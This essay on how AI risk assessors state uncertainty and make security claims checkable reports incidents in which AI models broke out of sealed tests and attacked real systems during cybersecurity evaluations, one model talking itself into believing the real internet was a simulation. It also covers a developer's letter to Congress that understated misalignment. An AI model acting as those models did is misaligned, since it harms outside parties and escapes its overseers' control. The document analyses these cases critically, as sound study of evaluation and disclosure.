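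A single word can have the same effect. Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work* quotes Senator Chris Murphy, who wrote that an OpenAI model's "escape" should frighten everyone. It also quotes the *Washington Post*'s editors, who objected to that description of the summer's incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. "Escape" fits OpenAI's case better, because its models used an unknown software flaw to break out of a sealed test, whereas Anthropic's models went through a connection that people had left open by mistake.

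### Can an assessor leave values out?

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that an assessor can't avoid advocacy altogether by reporting only what the evidence shows. Evidence never proves a hypothesis conclusively, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, people rightly demand much more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

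Suppose that restricting Heron would cost $1 million and prevent the attack. If the attack has a 2 percent chance of happening, the restriction is worth its price when the attack would do more than $50 million of damage. Two people who agree on the 2 percent can therefore disagree about whether to treat Heron as safe.

Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists can report how probable a hypothesis is instead of accepting or rejecting it, and leave the decision to people who know what is at stake. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. A doctor about to inoculate a child needs to be surer that the batch is safe than a vet about to inoculate a monkey. No single verdict on the batch would suit them both, but they can use the same probability to make their own decisions.

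Rudner had foreseen this reply. He thought that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted another hypothesis, namely that the probability has that value. Jeffrey denied this, and he seems to have been right, because an assessor can be 2 percent confident of something without accepting any hypothesis about that number.

Heather Douglas gave Rudner better support in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) by examining choices that scientists make before they have a probability to report. In one of her cases, pathologists studying dioxin, a toxic pollutant, examined slides of rat livers for tumours. Some slides were borderline, and experts counted different numbers of tumours on the same set. A pathologist who counts every doubtful growth as malignant will miss fewer dangers but raise more false alarms. The scorers of Heron's first trial would face a similar choice if three of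 the novices who failed had got into the practice network but taken nothing. Counting those three as successes would raise the result from 4 out of 20 to 7.

Douglas thinks scientists may ask for stronger evidence because an error would have serious consequences, but they must not accept a claim because they want it to be true.

Gregor Betz, who takes Jeffrey's side, argued in 2013 that scientists can avoid such choices by hedging. Heron's developer could report "between 4 and 7 out of 20". That works for one doubtful choice, but a risk assessment may involve hundreds, and a range that allowed for all of them might be too wide to use. A further problem, which Katie Steele pointed out in 2012, is that an expert who has to report on a fixed scale must round her estimate, and to decide which way, she has to consider which error would be worse. An estimate of "about 5 percent" for Heron could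 become either "low" or "moderate".

Jeffrey's advice is still a good starting point for a published rating, since a small company and a hospital can use the same number for different decisions. But the assessor should also publish the choices that Douglas and Steele describe, including how she scored doubtful cases and which way she rounded.

### A precaution without a verdict

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 protections, which include stronger security and filters against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company had not concluded that Opus 4 was capable enough to require these protections, but wrote that it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for every earlier model. In one trial, participants who drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high with Opus 4 as without it.

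Rudner's argument explains why a company might add protections before deciding whether a model is dangerous. Unnecessary protections would block some biologists' legitimate questions, but the harm from lacking necessary ones could be enormous. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the protections if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold, so adding them did not commit it to the belief that the model was dangerous.

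The statement still gave no probability. "We can't rule it out" is true whether the chance is 1 percent or 60 percent, and those would justify quite different levels of concern. A reader who heard only that Anthropic had activated its strongest protections so far could easily have thought the risk was confirmed, when the protections were a precaution.

### Being effective and being honest

The climate scientist Stephen Schneider described the conflict between accuracy and advocacy in *Discover* magazine in 1989. As a scientist, he felt bound to include every doubt and caveat. But he also wanted to prevent dangerous climate change. That required public support, which in turn required media coverage, and the media preferred frightening scenarios and simple, dramatic statements. He said each scientist has to decide "what the right balance is between being effective and being honest", and added,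 "I hope that means being both." Critics often quoted the passage without its last sentence, which made it look like permission to exaggerate.

Schneider's solution was to look for metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and to back up short statements with longer ones. A listener who wanted more than the soundbite could read an article, and then a book with all the caveats. This layering works only if the short version fairly summarizes the long one.

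METR measured AI models by the length of the software tasks they could complete, based on how long those tasks take human experts. In *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), Marcus and Ernest Davis thought the technical report was mostly careful, with suitable warnings about how far the results might generalise. But they criticised METR for dropping those warnings in its blog and tweets. Other people, they wrote, then applied the trend to thinking tasks of every kind. Separately, they thought METR's measure made little sense. Even a perfect measure of software tasks would not have justified the wider claim.

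In *The Honest Broker* (2007), Roger Pielke Jr. described four roles that experts can take when they speak. A "pure scientist" would publish the results of Heron's trial and leave their use to others. A "science arbiter" would answer a factual question from a company, such as whether Heron can get past a particular firewall. An "issue advocate" would argue for one policy, such as a law requiring filters. An "honest broker" would set out several policies, including some she dislikes, and explain the likely consequences of each.

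Pielke accepts all four roles but objects to "stealth issue advocacy", in which an expert presents a political preference as though it followed from the science. "Heron's risk is moderate, so Congress must license such models" is an example, because the conclusion also depends on how much risk people should accept and what licensing would cost. Even an honest broker makes some value judgements, since she has to choose which policies to include.

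AISI acted as a science arbiter when it tested Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Stephenson Harwood, a law firm, describes AISI's task as finding out whether the model's cyber abilities were a real step change, rather than judging Anthropic's motives. A developer can't confine itself to one role so easily, because it assesses its models, sells them and lobbies over the laws that govern them.

### Understatement and false alarms

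Schneider's critics worried that scientists would exaggerate. In *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* (2013), Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and two colleagues compared earlier projections with later observations and concluded that scientists had instead underpredicted at least some important effects of warming. They attributed this to the value scientists place on restraint and scepticism, which leads them to ask for more evidence for a dramatic claim than for an undramatic one.

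In 2007, for example, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) projected that sea levels would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. The range left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice into the sea, which scientists did not yet know how to estimate. The IPCC stated this omission and gave no upper bound, but readers could easily mistake 59 centimetres for one. The same assessment also overstated a risk with its claim that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, which the IPCC withdrew in 2010. A general tendency to understate risk therefore does not justify revising every estimate upwards.

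AI developers also have reasons to understate risk. In June 2026 a columnist at Lawfare advised Anthropic to "shut up about how dangerous its models are", because governments don't like to hear about a "cyber apocalypse". METR found that Anthropic's August report had understated how fast the company's research was accelerating, which shows that even a developer known for warnings can err towards reassurance.

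False alarms can do harm. In a 2009 study of American tornado warnings, Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with higher false-alarm rates. An increase of one standard deviation in that rate was associated with 12 to 29 percent more expected deaths. In a 2015 experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, volunteers decided each night whether to salt a town's roads against ice. Very frequent false alarms made them trust the advice less, but modest changes in the rate made little difference. Telling them the probability of freezing improved their decisions.

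The last result is encouraging for anyone who has to warn about unlikely disasters. If an assessor gives ten independent warnings, each of a 10 percent risk, there is about a one in three chance that none will come true. Her audience can see that this record is unremarkable if she published the 10 percent figure, but if she said only that something terrible might happen, she will seem to have raised false alarms.

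In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several paragraphs of plausible text, but released only a much smaller version, citing possible malicious uses such as fake news and impersonation. It called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. Newspapers reported that the model was too dangerous to release. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two computer scientists had published their own version.

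OpenAI warned that GPT-2 could cause serious harm and delayed the full release as a precaution. A prediction of serious harm would have been wrong, but OpenAI did not make one. If it had thought serious harm was 5 percent likely, it would have expected nine months without any, and the delay might still have been worthwhile. Because OpenAI published no probability, nobody can check whether the precaution was proportionate, and many people remember only the alarm.

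### Was the warning about Mythos Preview marketing?

The same suspicion arose in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company did not release it generally but gave access to selected organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could repair their software first.

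Two days later the AI researcher Yann LeCun called the reaction "BS from self-delusion", as NewsX reported. Newport was more moderate in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* He pointed out that earlier models could already find vulnerabilities, and that Mythos Preview had scored 83.1 percent on a well-known cybersecurity benchmark, against 66.6 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. He saw this as solid incremental progress. But the same scores mean that the new model failed about half as often, so the benchmark alone isn't enough to tell whether the progress was incremental.

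The fiercest criticism came from a security blog post, flyingpenguin's *Anthropic Mythos as Valuable as a Firehose in a Blizzard*. The post accepted that "the capability is real" but called the framing "theatre". It accused Anthropic of publishing adjectives instead of the error rates that the security industry publishes, and of giving access only to partners who had little reason to challenge its claims. It also cited a test in which the security company AISLE gave eight small, cheap models the code containing some of the flaws Anthropic had advertised. All eight detected the most prominent flaw.

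AISLE's test shows that recognising a flaw when given the right piece of code is not a rare ability. Searching a whole operating system is harder, because a useful model must also avoid flagging sound code. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and five are vulnerable. A model that flags all five and a fifth of the sound ones produces about 2,000 false alarms. The security expert Bruce Schneier dismissed AISLE's result on similar grounds. But critics were right to ask for the false-positive rate of Mythos Preview's unfiltered output, which he later acknowledged that nobody outside knew either.

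Independent tests soon supported the central claim about capability. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model solved 73 percent of expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish AISI's 32-step simulated attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that a newer version finished the same attack in six of ten attempts the following month, and finished a second simulation, which no model had completed before, in three of ten.

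AISI cautioned that its simulated networks had no defenders and that the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target. GPT-5.5 also completed the 32-step attack that April, which suggests that Anthropic's lead was short.

Results from real software supported the same conclusion. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* reports that Anthropic had counted more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities by late May, and that Mozilla patched 271 in a single version of Firefox while testing the model. Mozilla's figure is smaller but better evidence, because the people responsible for the software thought the flaws worth fixing.

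IBTimes UK also describes how a warning became exaggerated as it spread. In June, Senator Mark Warner repeated a general's remark that Mythos had broken into almost all of the National Security Agency's classified systems within hours. The general was describing an authorised test, but social media posts left that out, and readers thought it was a real breach.

This evidence undermines LeCun's dismissal and is more consistent with Newport's view, at least about how far the model stood above its rivals. Anthropic was right that the model could find and exploit serious flaws, but AISI's tests did not establish how dangerous it would be to a well-defended company. The tests also could not show whether restricting access was the best policy, since that depends on how quickly defenders could use the delay.

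### What an interest can tell an audience

The warning could be true and also serve as marketing, since Mythos Preview's reputation brought Anthropic publicity and may have helped it charge high prices. In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, had already accused the company of "regulatory capture", meaning that it exaggerated dangers to obtain rules that would burden smaller rivals. Dario Amodei replied that California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, exempted startups, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei backs President Trump on AI policy*.

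But the warning had drawbacks too. In a reply to a critic, which Mowshowitz reproduced, Amodei said that Anthropic had models of this class in February but did not release them generally until June. He thought the company had probably given up much of a several-month lead. As the Lawfare columnist argued, alarm can also bring unwelcome attention from governments.

Other speakers have interests too. AISLE sells its own AI security tools, and benefits if customers think they don't need Anthropic's. A campaign group may raise more money when people are frightened, and a company selling shares may overstate risks to protect itself from lawsuits, as Anthropic might have done in its prospectus. After OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, SAN's *Frontier AI models escaped testing safeguards as Trump weighs regulations* quoted the security researcher Marcus Hutchins, who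 called the statement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". The break-in had still happened, even if he was right about the motive.

A speaker's interests affect how strong their statement is as evidence. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a new model is dangerous. A disinterested tester would issue a warning 90 percent of the time if the model is dangerous and 10 percent of the time if it isn't, so his warning should raise her estimate to 50 percent. A company that profits from alarm might issue one 90 percent of the time if the model is dangerous and 60 percent of the time if it isn't, so its warning should raise her estimate only to about 14 percent. She should give the company's warning much less weight, but she shouldn't treat it as a sign that the model is safe. She should also look for evidence that doesn't depend on the company, such as AISI's tests.

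### The letter to Congress

Anthropic had the opposite temptation after its models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), it judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs a model during a test.) Anthropic based this judgement largely on the models' written reasoning, in which they often described the real internet as part of a simulation.

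On 10 August Representative Greg Casar of Texas wrote to ask for an explanation. Four days later Anthropic cited the incidents when it raised its misalignment rating. Yet its 24 August letter to Casar, which it later walked back, blamed the misconfiguration and not "misaligned goals". A week after that letter, Anthropic gave the public a more serious account than it had given Congress, announcing that it had provisionally found two alignment problems behind the incidents, in addition to the failure of operational security.

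The letter did include some of the evidence against its own interpretation. In his reply of 2 September, Casar (2026) quoted Anthropic's admission that Claude Mythos 5 had "correctly identified" that uploading its malicious software would be a real attack if the internet were real. The model had then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. Casar complained that Anthropic had given very little information about the results of the follow-up experiments it mentioned, and had withheld the logs that would let outsiders check its claims.

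Anthropic published the results later in September. Researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points within the incident, with the record edited to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, which saw individual pieces of the evidence without the preceding history, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and that its reasoning had been biased towards continuing the task. The company wrote that it should not have used what Claude said to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

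The phrase about "misaligned goals" may be correct if read narrowly, because Anthropic still found no sign that the models had pursued any goal beyond the assigned task. But a model can be misaligned without a secret goal, for example if it will harm strangers to finish a legitimate exercise. A member of Congress who read that the incidents were not evidence of misaligned goals would probably have concluded, wrongly, that they were not evidence of misalignment.

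The letter may have been a mistake rather than a deliberate attempt to mislead. Its main claim repeated the July analysis, and Ethan Perez, a researcher at Anthropic, said publicly that it did not reflect the company's best understanding. Anthropic's later tests supported another of the letter's claims, that the safeguards on released models would have prevented the incidents. But the company was more confident about the cause than its unfinished investigation justified, and the error favoured the company.

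### Two tests for a public statement

An audience usually can't find out why someone made a statement, but it can ask whether the speaker would have given the same evidence as much prominence if it had pointed the other way. In a July post, Anthropic gave several reasons for "cautious optimism", one of which was that its most recent model had stopped attacking, in a single run, when it identified its target as real. If that model had been the only one to continue, Anthropic might well have said that one run was too little evidence for pessimism. The company did say that it needed to do more testing. When it reran the model from points within the incident, the model kept attacking in most cases, so the July post had made a partly lucky outcome look like a trend.

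Critics can fail this test too. The flyingpenguin post faulted Anthropic for not publishing a false-positive rate, but praised AISLE's result without giving one for the small models.

Readers can also check whether the speaker has stated the estimate, the caution and the recommendation separately. After its September review, Heron's developer could tell a newspaper: "We estimate a 9 percent chance of a serious attack within a year. We would restrict the network-security features even at 5 percent, because an attack would do far more harm than the loss of sales. We think the law should require our competitors to do the same." Such a law would benefit the developer, which would no longer lose customers to less careful rivals. A reader who distrusts the recommendation for that reason can still examine the evidence for the 9 percent estimate, and a company deciding whether to check its networks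 needs only the estimate.

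## Which security claims can be checked

Suppose Heron's developer also told the newspaper that no AI model is secure unless its maker restricts the network-security features. Nobody could prove this wrong. A critic might point to a rival model that has had no restrictions for two years and has never played a part in an attack, but the developer could reply that the attack hasn't happened yet. The Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley showed in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016) that the same reply can be used to defend any claim that a measure is necessary for security.

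### Why security measures accumulate

Herley's argument starts from the point that a successful attack shows a system is insecure, but no observation shows that a system is secure, because an attack may still come. For example, Herley had used a password of six lowercase characters at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but that doesn't prove nobody will guess it tomorrow.

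To call a measure necessary for security is to say that every secure system has it. Only a secure system without the measure could refute this claim. But nobody can observe that a system is secure, so no observation can refute the claim, whatever the measure is.

The list of required measures can therefore only grow, which Herley compares to a ratchet. A new attack, or just a plausible story about one, is reason enough to add a measure, but no later observation can justify removing it.

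Herley's main example is passwords. Experts have told people to make them long, mix different kinds of character, use a new one for every account, never write them down and change them regularly. Herley found no organisation that supported these rules with evidence of better outcomes. Each rule may be enough to stop a particular attack, but people came to treat them all as necessary. Someone with 100 accounts and a strong random password for each would have to memorise 4,525 random bits, which is like learning pi to 1,362 places. No one knows which rules to drop first either. In a survey Herley cites, 231 security experts disagreed widely about which advice mattered most.

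A mathematical proof of security doesn't solve the problem, because it depends on assumptions about the attacker. If a company wrongly assumes that attackers can't do something, a successful attack will reveal the mistake. But if it wrongly assumes that they can do something, such as get a copy of its password file, nothing will happen to reveal the mistake.

### Claims that an observation can refute

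Herley's argument covers only some claims about security. These examples concern Heron's filter.

| Claim | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|
| "Heron is not secure without the filter." | None |
| "The filter is enough to stop novices." | One novice gets attack code past it |
| "The filter halves the number of break-ins by people using Heron." | Break-ins are about as common without it |
| "Without the filter, Heron will play a part in a publicly known attack by 1 March." | 1 March comes with no such attack |

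The third claim is probably the most useful for deciding whether to keep the filter, but its defenders could explain away a disappointing result. In Herley's comparison, passengers on ships with and without lifeboats have the same experience unless a ship sinks. He proposes stating in advance when the measure should make a visible difference. These conditions have to be precise, because nobody could show that an attacker was, say, "sufficiently motivated".

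Herley's standard is also strict. An observation may be evidence that a system is secure even if it can't prove it. If passwords like his failed at a rate of 20 percent a year, he would have had only a 3.5 percent chance of going fifteen years without a failure. At 5 percent a year, the chance would have been 46 percent. His experience therefore favours the lower rate by a factor of 13, although it is only one account.

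Security rules can also be relaxed. In 2010 researchers at the University of North Carolina showed that people changed their passwords so predictably that someone who knew an old one could break into 17 percent of accounts with about five guesses. In 2017 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advised organisations to stop forcing regular changes. It was enough to show that the rule was a nuisance and did less good than people had assumed; nobody had to prove that an account was secure without it. But the correction was slow. In an interview, *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime's Impact and Cybersecurity's Effectiveness* (2017), Herley said that some mistakes were unavoidable, but that experts need not have taken decades to discover theirs.

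In their 2017 survey, *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, Herley and Paul van Oorschot examine whether security research is a science. They accept that falsifiability is an imperfect test, since people can disagree about what counts as a refutation. Karl Popper, who proposed it, once called Darwinism untestable and later took that back. But they think that stating what evidence would count against a claim forces people to make vague terms precise. They also argue that a proof can't guarantee anything about a real system, because only observation can show whether the system fits the proof's assumptions.

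Böhme (2024), in *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening*, is more optimistic about proofs. One of his examples is seL4, a small operating-system core whose developers wrote 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code, partly to show that it kept secrets confidential. Four years later, the Spectre attack extracted secrets from tiny differences in timing, which the proof did not cover. Böhme argues that defenders should use each such failure to repair both the system and the method they used to check it, then look for the next. This should make claims that defences are sufficient steadily more reliable. The ratchet remains, though, because each round adds a defence without removing any.

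### What a failed test shows about a model

The same asymmetry applies to AI capabilities. One demonstration proves that a model can do something under the conditions of the test. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) reported that the model had turned known Firefox flaws into working attacks 181 times, where Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. The test left out some of the browser's defences, so the result shows that the model can write such attacks, but not that it could take over a fully protected browser.

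A failure proves much less than a success. Mythos Preview also found a flaw in a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps customers apart on a shared server, but could not turn it into a working attack. The model may have lacked the ability, or it may have needed a better prompt, better tools or another hundred attempts. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) says a claim that a model can't do something is "only as good as the effort spent asking". *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic research on AI capabilities, cites METR's finding that on some tasks the way testers draw out a model's abilities matters much more than which version they test. If a report says "Heron can't write ransomware" without describing how Heron was tested, readers can conclude only that it failed in one test configuration.

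Developers can make a security claim too strong to establish or too weak to refute. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives a sample claim that a system can't cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used". One successful attempt to cause such harm would refute the claim, but no number of failed attempts could establish it. When a developer says of a dangerous capability, "We cannot rule it out", that stays true however many tests the model fails. If a policy requires protections until the developer can rule out a capability, failed tests alone therefore can't end them. For example, Anthropic could lift its precautionary protections for Claude Opus 4 only by first deciding how much unsuccessful testing would be enough.

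Heron's developer could report its testing like this: "Four experienced testers spent 300 hours and $50,000 trying to get Heron to write working ransomware with the filter off, and failed. The same team succeeded in 40 hours with a model known to have this ability. We will treat Heron as unable to write ransomware until a search on this scale succeeds or until 1 March, whichever comes first." The claim has an end date because prompts and tools improve. *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025) says more generally that all security claims have a lifetime.

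A failed $50,000 search for an ability doesn't prove that the ability is absent, but readers can compare that budget with the resources of the attackers they are worried about. The result is fairly reassuring about petty criminals and much less so about a government.

Cryptographers want similar records from AI developers. Mowshowitz's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* quotes a November 2026 statement by the Cryptography Incident Review Group, an independent body of leading cryptographers. The statement asked developers to share what they had tried, which systems resisted attack and how much effort they had devoted to each. Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate* reports an argument by one member, Chris Peikert, that uncertainty about how AI performs against widely used codes does real damage because it could lead people to abandon sound ones.

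### Rewriting a claim about cyberattacks

The claim "This model gives significant help to cyber attackers" is hard to refute because almost every word in it can be read in more than one way. If novices get no help, for example, the speaker may have meant experts. Heron's developer has to add six things to make the claim checkable.

| Part | Question it settles | Entry for Heron |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Help for whom? | Adults with no training in computer security |
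| Baseline | Compared with what? | A search engine and the best model released before Heron |
| Resources | With how much time, money and access? | Five working days and $200 of usage, with the filter off |
| Outcome | What counts as significant help? | A success rate at least 25 percentage points higher at stealing a marked file from a practice network |
| Deadline | By when? | 31 March |
| Data source | Who decides, and from what? | An outside evaluator, from network logs that don't show who used Heron |

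The claim could be checked if it read, "By 31 March, an outside evaluator will ask 200 adults with no security training to steal a marked file from a practice network within five working days. Half will have $200 of usage on Heron with its filter off, and the other half will have a search engine and $200 of usage on the best earlier model. The success rate, measured from the network logs, will be at least 25 percentage points higher in the Heron group."

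The developer should also say in advance what result would refute the claim. It could say that the claim fails if the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely below 25 points. If 20 people succeeded with Heron and 15 without it, the interval would run from about −6 to 16, and the claim would fail. With 35 and 15 successes, the interval would run from about 8 to 32, which would leave the claim unsettled. Heron's first trial had only 20 people in each group, so even a difference of 5 points would have left an interval reaching past 28 and could not have refuted the claim. If nobody runs the trial by the deadline, the developer should withdraw the claim.

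A trial like this measures ability. Claims about actual harm need data on real attacks, and companies that make such claims rarely say which data they mean. On 27 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the signatories predicted more attacks, of increasing complexity, in the months ahead. The prediction may well be right, but as reported it has no baseline or end date, so one bad week would seem to confirm it even though a quiet autumn wouldn't count against it.

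American hospitals must report large data breaches to the Department of Health and Human Services, which publishes the reports. The signatories could have predicted that hospitals would report at least 50 percent more hacking incidents in the year from September 2026 than in the year before. A smaller increase would refute the prediction, but a larger one would not show that AI was the cause. For that, they would need a second measure, such as the share of incidents in which investigators found evidence of AI use.

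Warnings are also hard to check because people may act on them. If hospitals strengthened their defences because of the letter, the predicted increase might not happen, even though the companies had been right about the danger. Herley's remedy works here too, because the prediction could cover only hospitals that take more than 30 days to install critical security updates. The data would probably have to come from insurers. Adding a probability would also let others score the forecast.

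### When the evidence has to stay secret

Sometimes publishing the evidence would help attackers. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses "aren't an immediate threat to the public" and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, newer algorithms designed to resist quantum computers. The companies had told the US government but did not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries.

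The announcement contains two claims, that the companies have found weaknesses and that nobody can exploit them yet. The companies could prove the first by showing the weaknesses to someone. The second is harder to support because it depends on a failed search for a practical attack. Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount* reports the government as saying that recent AI advances do not yet pose an immediate and widespread threat. "Immediate" sets no time limit, and an attack on a handful of people would not contradict the statement because it would not be widespread.

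A hash commitment can make a secret claim partly checkable. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing a single comma in the file changes the string completely, and nobody knows a practical way to work back from the string to the file or to make a second file with the same string. A company can therefore publish the string today and the file next year, and anyone can check that the two match.

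In April, Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic published 15 hashes of reports and attack programs for flaws found by Mythos Preview. They withheld the documents themselves because more than 99 percent of the flaws had no patch yet, but promised to release each one within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the people responsible for the software. A hash shows that the company had a certain file on a certain date, but they acknowledged that the file "could be empty".

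Anthropic now keeps a public ledger of such commitments, with 7,349 entries by 2 November. The "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash appeared, so an outsider can rely only on the day someone outside the company first saw the hash. A company could also commit to many contradictory findings and reveal only the ones that turned out well. Anthropic guards against this by never removing a hash, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026). But if it withdraws a finding before revealing it, readers see only the hash and the date, and can't tell what was wrong with the finding.

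A commitment can also leak its contents if they are easy to guess. On 29 November the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Charles Hoskinson, who said he had been briefed on Anthropic's forthcoming paper on cryptography, posted a hash of the paper's title. By the next morning someone had recovered the title, presumably by hashing guesses until one matched. Adding a long random string to the title before hashing it would have prevented this.

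Trusted reviewers can judge whether a finding is real and how much it matters, which a hash can't show. That paper was one of several on lattices, the mathematics behind some post-quantum codes. These papers are unrelated to the weaknesses in the joint statement. Anthropic showed the results to several cryptographers on 16 November. Two weeks later, the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concluded that the main attack needed vastly more computation than earlier attacks that were already far beyond practical reach. Anthropic said it had tested whether the attack could be extended into a practical threat and that "it could not". The cryptographers were more cautious and thought it reasonable to expect improvements soon.

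Readers have to trust that reviewers are competent and independent and that they saw everything important. METR's redacted study of Anthropic raised the same problem. Trust mattered less for the lattice results because Anthropic published the papers on the day the group published its assessment.

Publishing an attack in full allows the strongest check. In July Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and its designers withdrew the scheme a day later. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains on his blog, Cryptography Engineering (2026), that a complete attack like this is easy to verify because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the keys. A method that only speeds up an attack is harder to check. Anthropic announced such a method at the same time, against a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Claude took about a week to develop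 it, and two researchers then spent nearly a month becoming confident that it was correct.

Delaying disclosure postpones this check but still lets outsiders find exaggeration. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, compared the severity ratings in Anthropic's ledger after almost five months. Of the findings rated by both Claude and the software's maintainers, Claude had called 91.5 percent critical or high, and the maintainers only 51.3 percent. The delay also has to end on time, and in June Garrity counted ten findings that had passed Anthropic's 90-day deadline without appearing (*Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*).

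Anthropic thus used all three methods in 2026, but its joint statement with OpenAI includes no hash, names no independent reviewer and gives no date for releasing the evidence. Including a hash would have had little downside for the companies. They were already announcing that they had the findings, so it would have revealed nothing new about timing. If someone breaks a widely used code next spring, a description sealed with a hash in December could show the public whether the companies had known about that weakness or a different one.

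Promising a date to publish the details is harder for a weakness in cryptography than for a software flaw. A patch removes a software flaw, but switching to new encryption doesn't protect messages that someone has already recorded. The National Security Agency (NSA) warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to read later. The companies may therefore have good reason to keep the details secret long after everyone has switched, which makes independent reviewers more important. The government is an imperfect substitute because the NSA breaks encryption as well as protecting it.

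The companies could still have put a date on "immediate". They plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the end of June 2027, several years earlier than previously planned, so they could have said that they expect nobody to be able to use these weaknesses to read ordinary internet traffic before then. A public demonstration before that date would refute the claim. The absence of one would be weaker evidence for it, because a spy agency that had found the same weaknesses would not announce it. Reviewers could add to the evidence by reporting how much effort the companies had put into finding a practical attack and how close they came.

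## Forecasting practice and the record of forecasts about AI capabilities

If Anthropic and OpenAI had attached a probability and a deadline to their claim that nobody could soon exploit the cryptographic weaknesses they found, outsiders could have scored the forecast when the deadline passed. One score would be weak evidence of skill, because careless forecasters are sometimes lucky, but a few dozen would begin to show how much to trust the companies' next forecast.

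### What outsiders need to grade an assessor

Two analysts, Ana and Ben, forecast whether a novice will use Heron in an attack that costs a company more than $10 million. To grade them, an outsider needs numerical probabilities, since a forecast of "low" is compatible with any outcome. She also needs a deadline and resolution criteria, a written rule for deciding whether the event has happened. The rule might require an insurer's investigators to publish a report that names Heron, describes the attacker as untrained and puts the loss above $10 million. Finally, she needs a public log of every revision and a rule for scoring it.

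The best-known scoring rule is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 1. Forecasting contests usually average the score over every day a question is open, and each forecast stands until the forecaster changes it.

Ana puts the probability of the attack at 10 percent for six months, then raises it to 60 percent. Ben puts it at 30 percent throughout. The attack happens after nine months.

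| | Months 1–6 | Months 7–9 | Average over nine months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (10%, then 60%) | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| Ben (30%) | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

Ana's forecast was much closer on the day of the attack, but her late correction did not make up for her six months at 10 percent. She was still right to correct, because staying at 10 percent would have given her a score of 0.81. If Ben had also moved to 60 percent after six months, he would have scored 0.38. Without the log, Ana could quote only her last forecast and say that she had predicted the attack.

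A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. Ben thinks an event has a 30 percent chance of happening, and his score is the squared difference between his forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. He expects a score of 0.21 if he says 30 percent (0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09), and 0.25 if he says 10 percent or 50 percent. A rule that used the difference without squaring it would not be proper, because Ben would expect 0.42 for saying 30 percent and 0.30 for saying zero.

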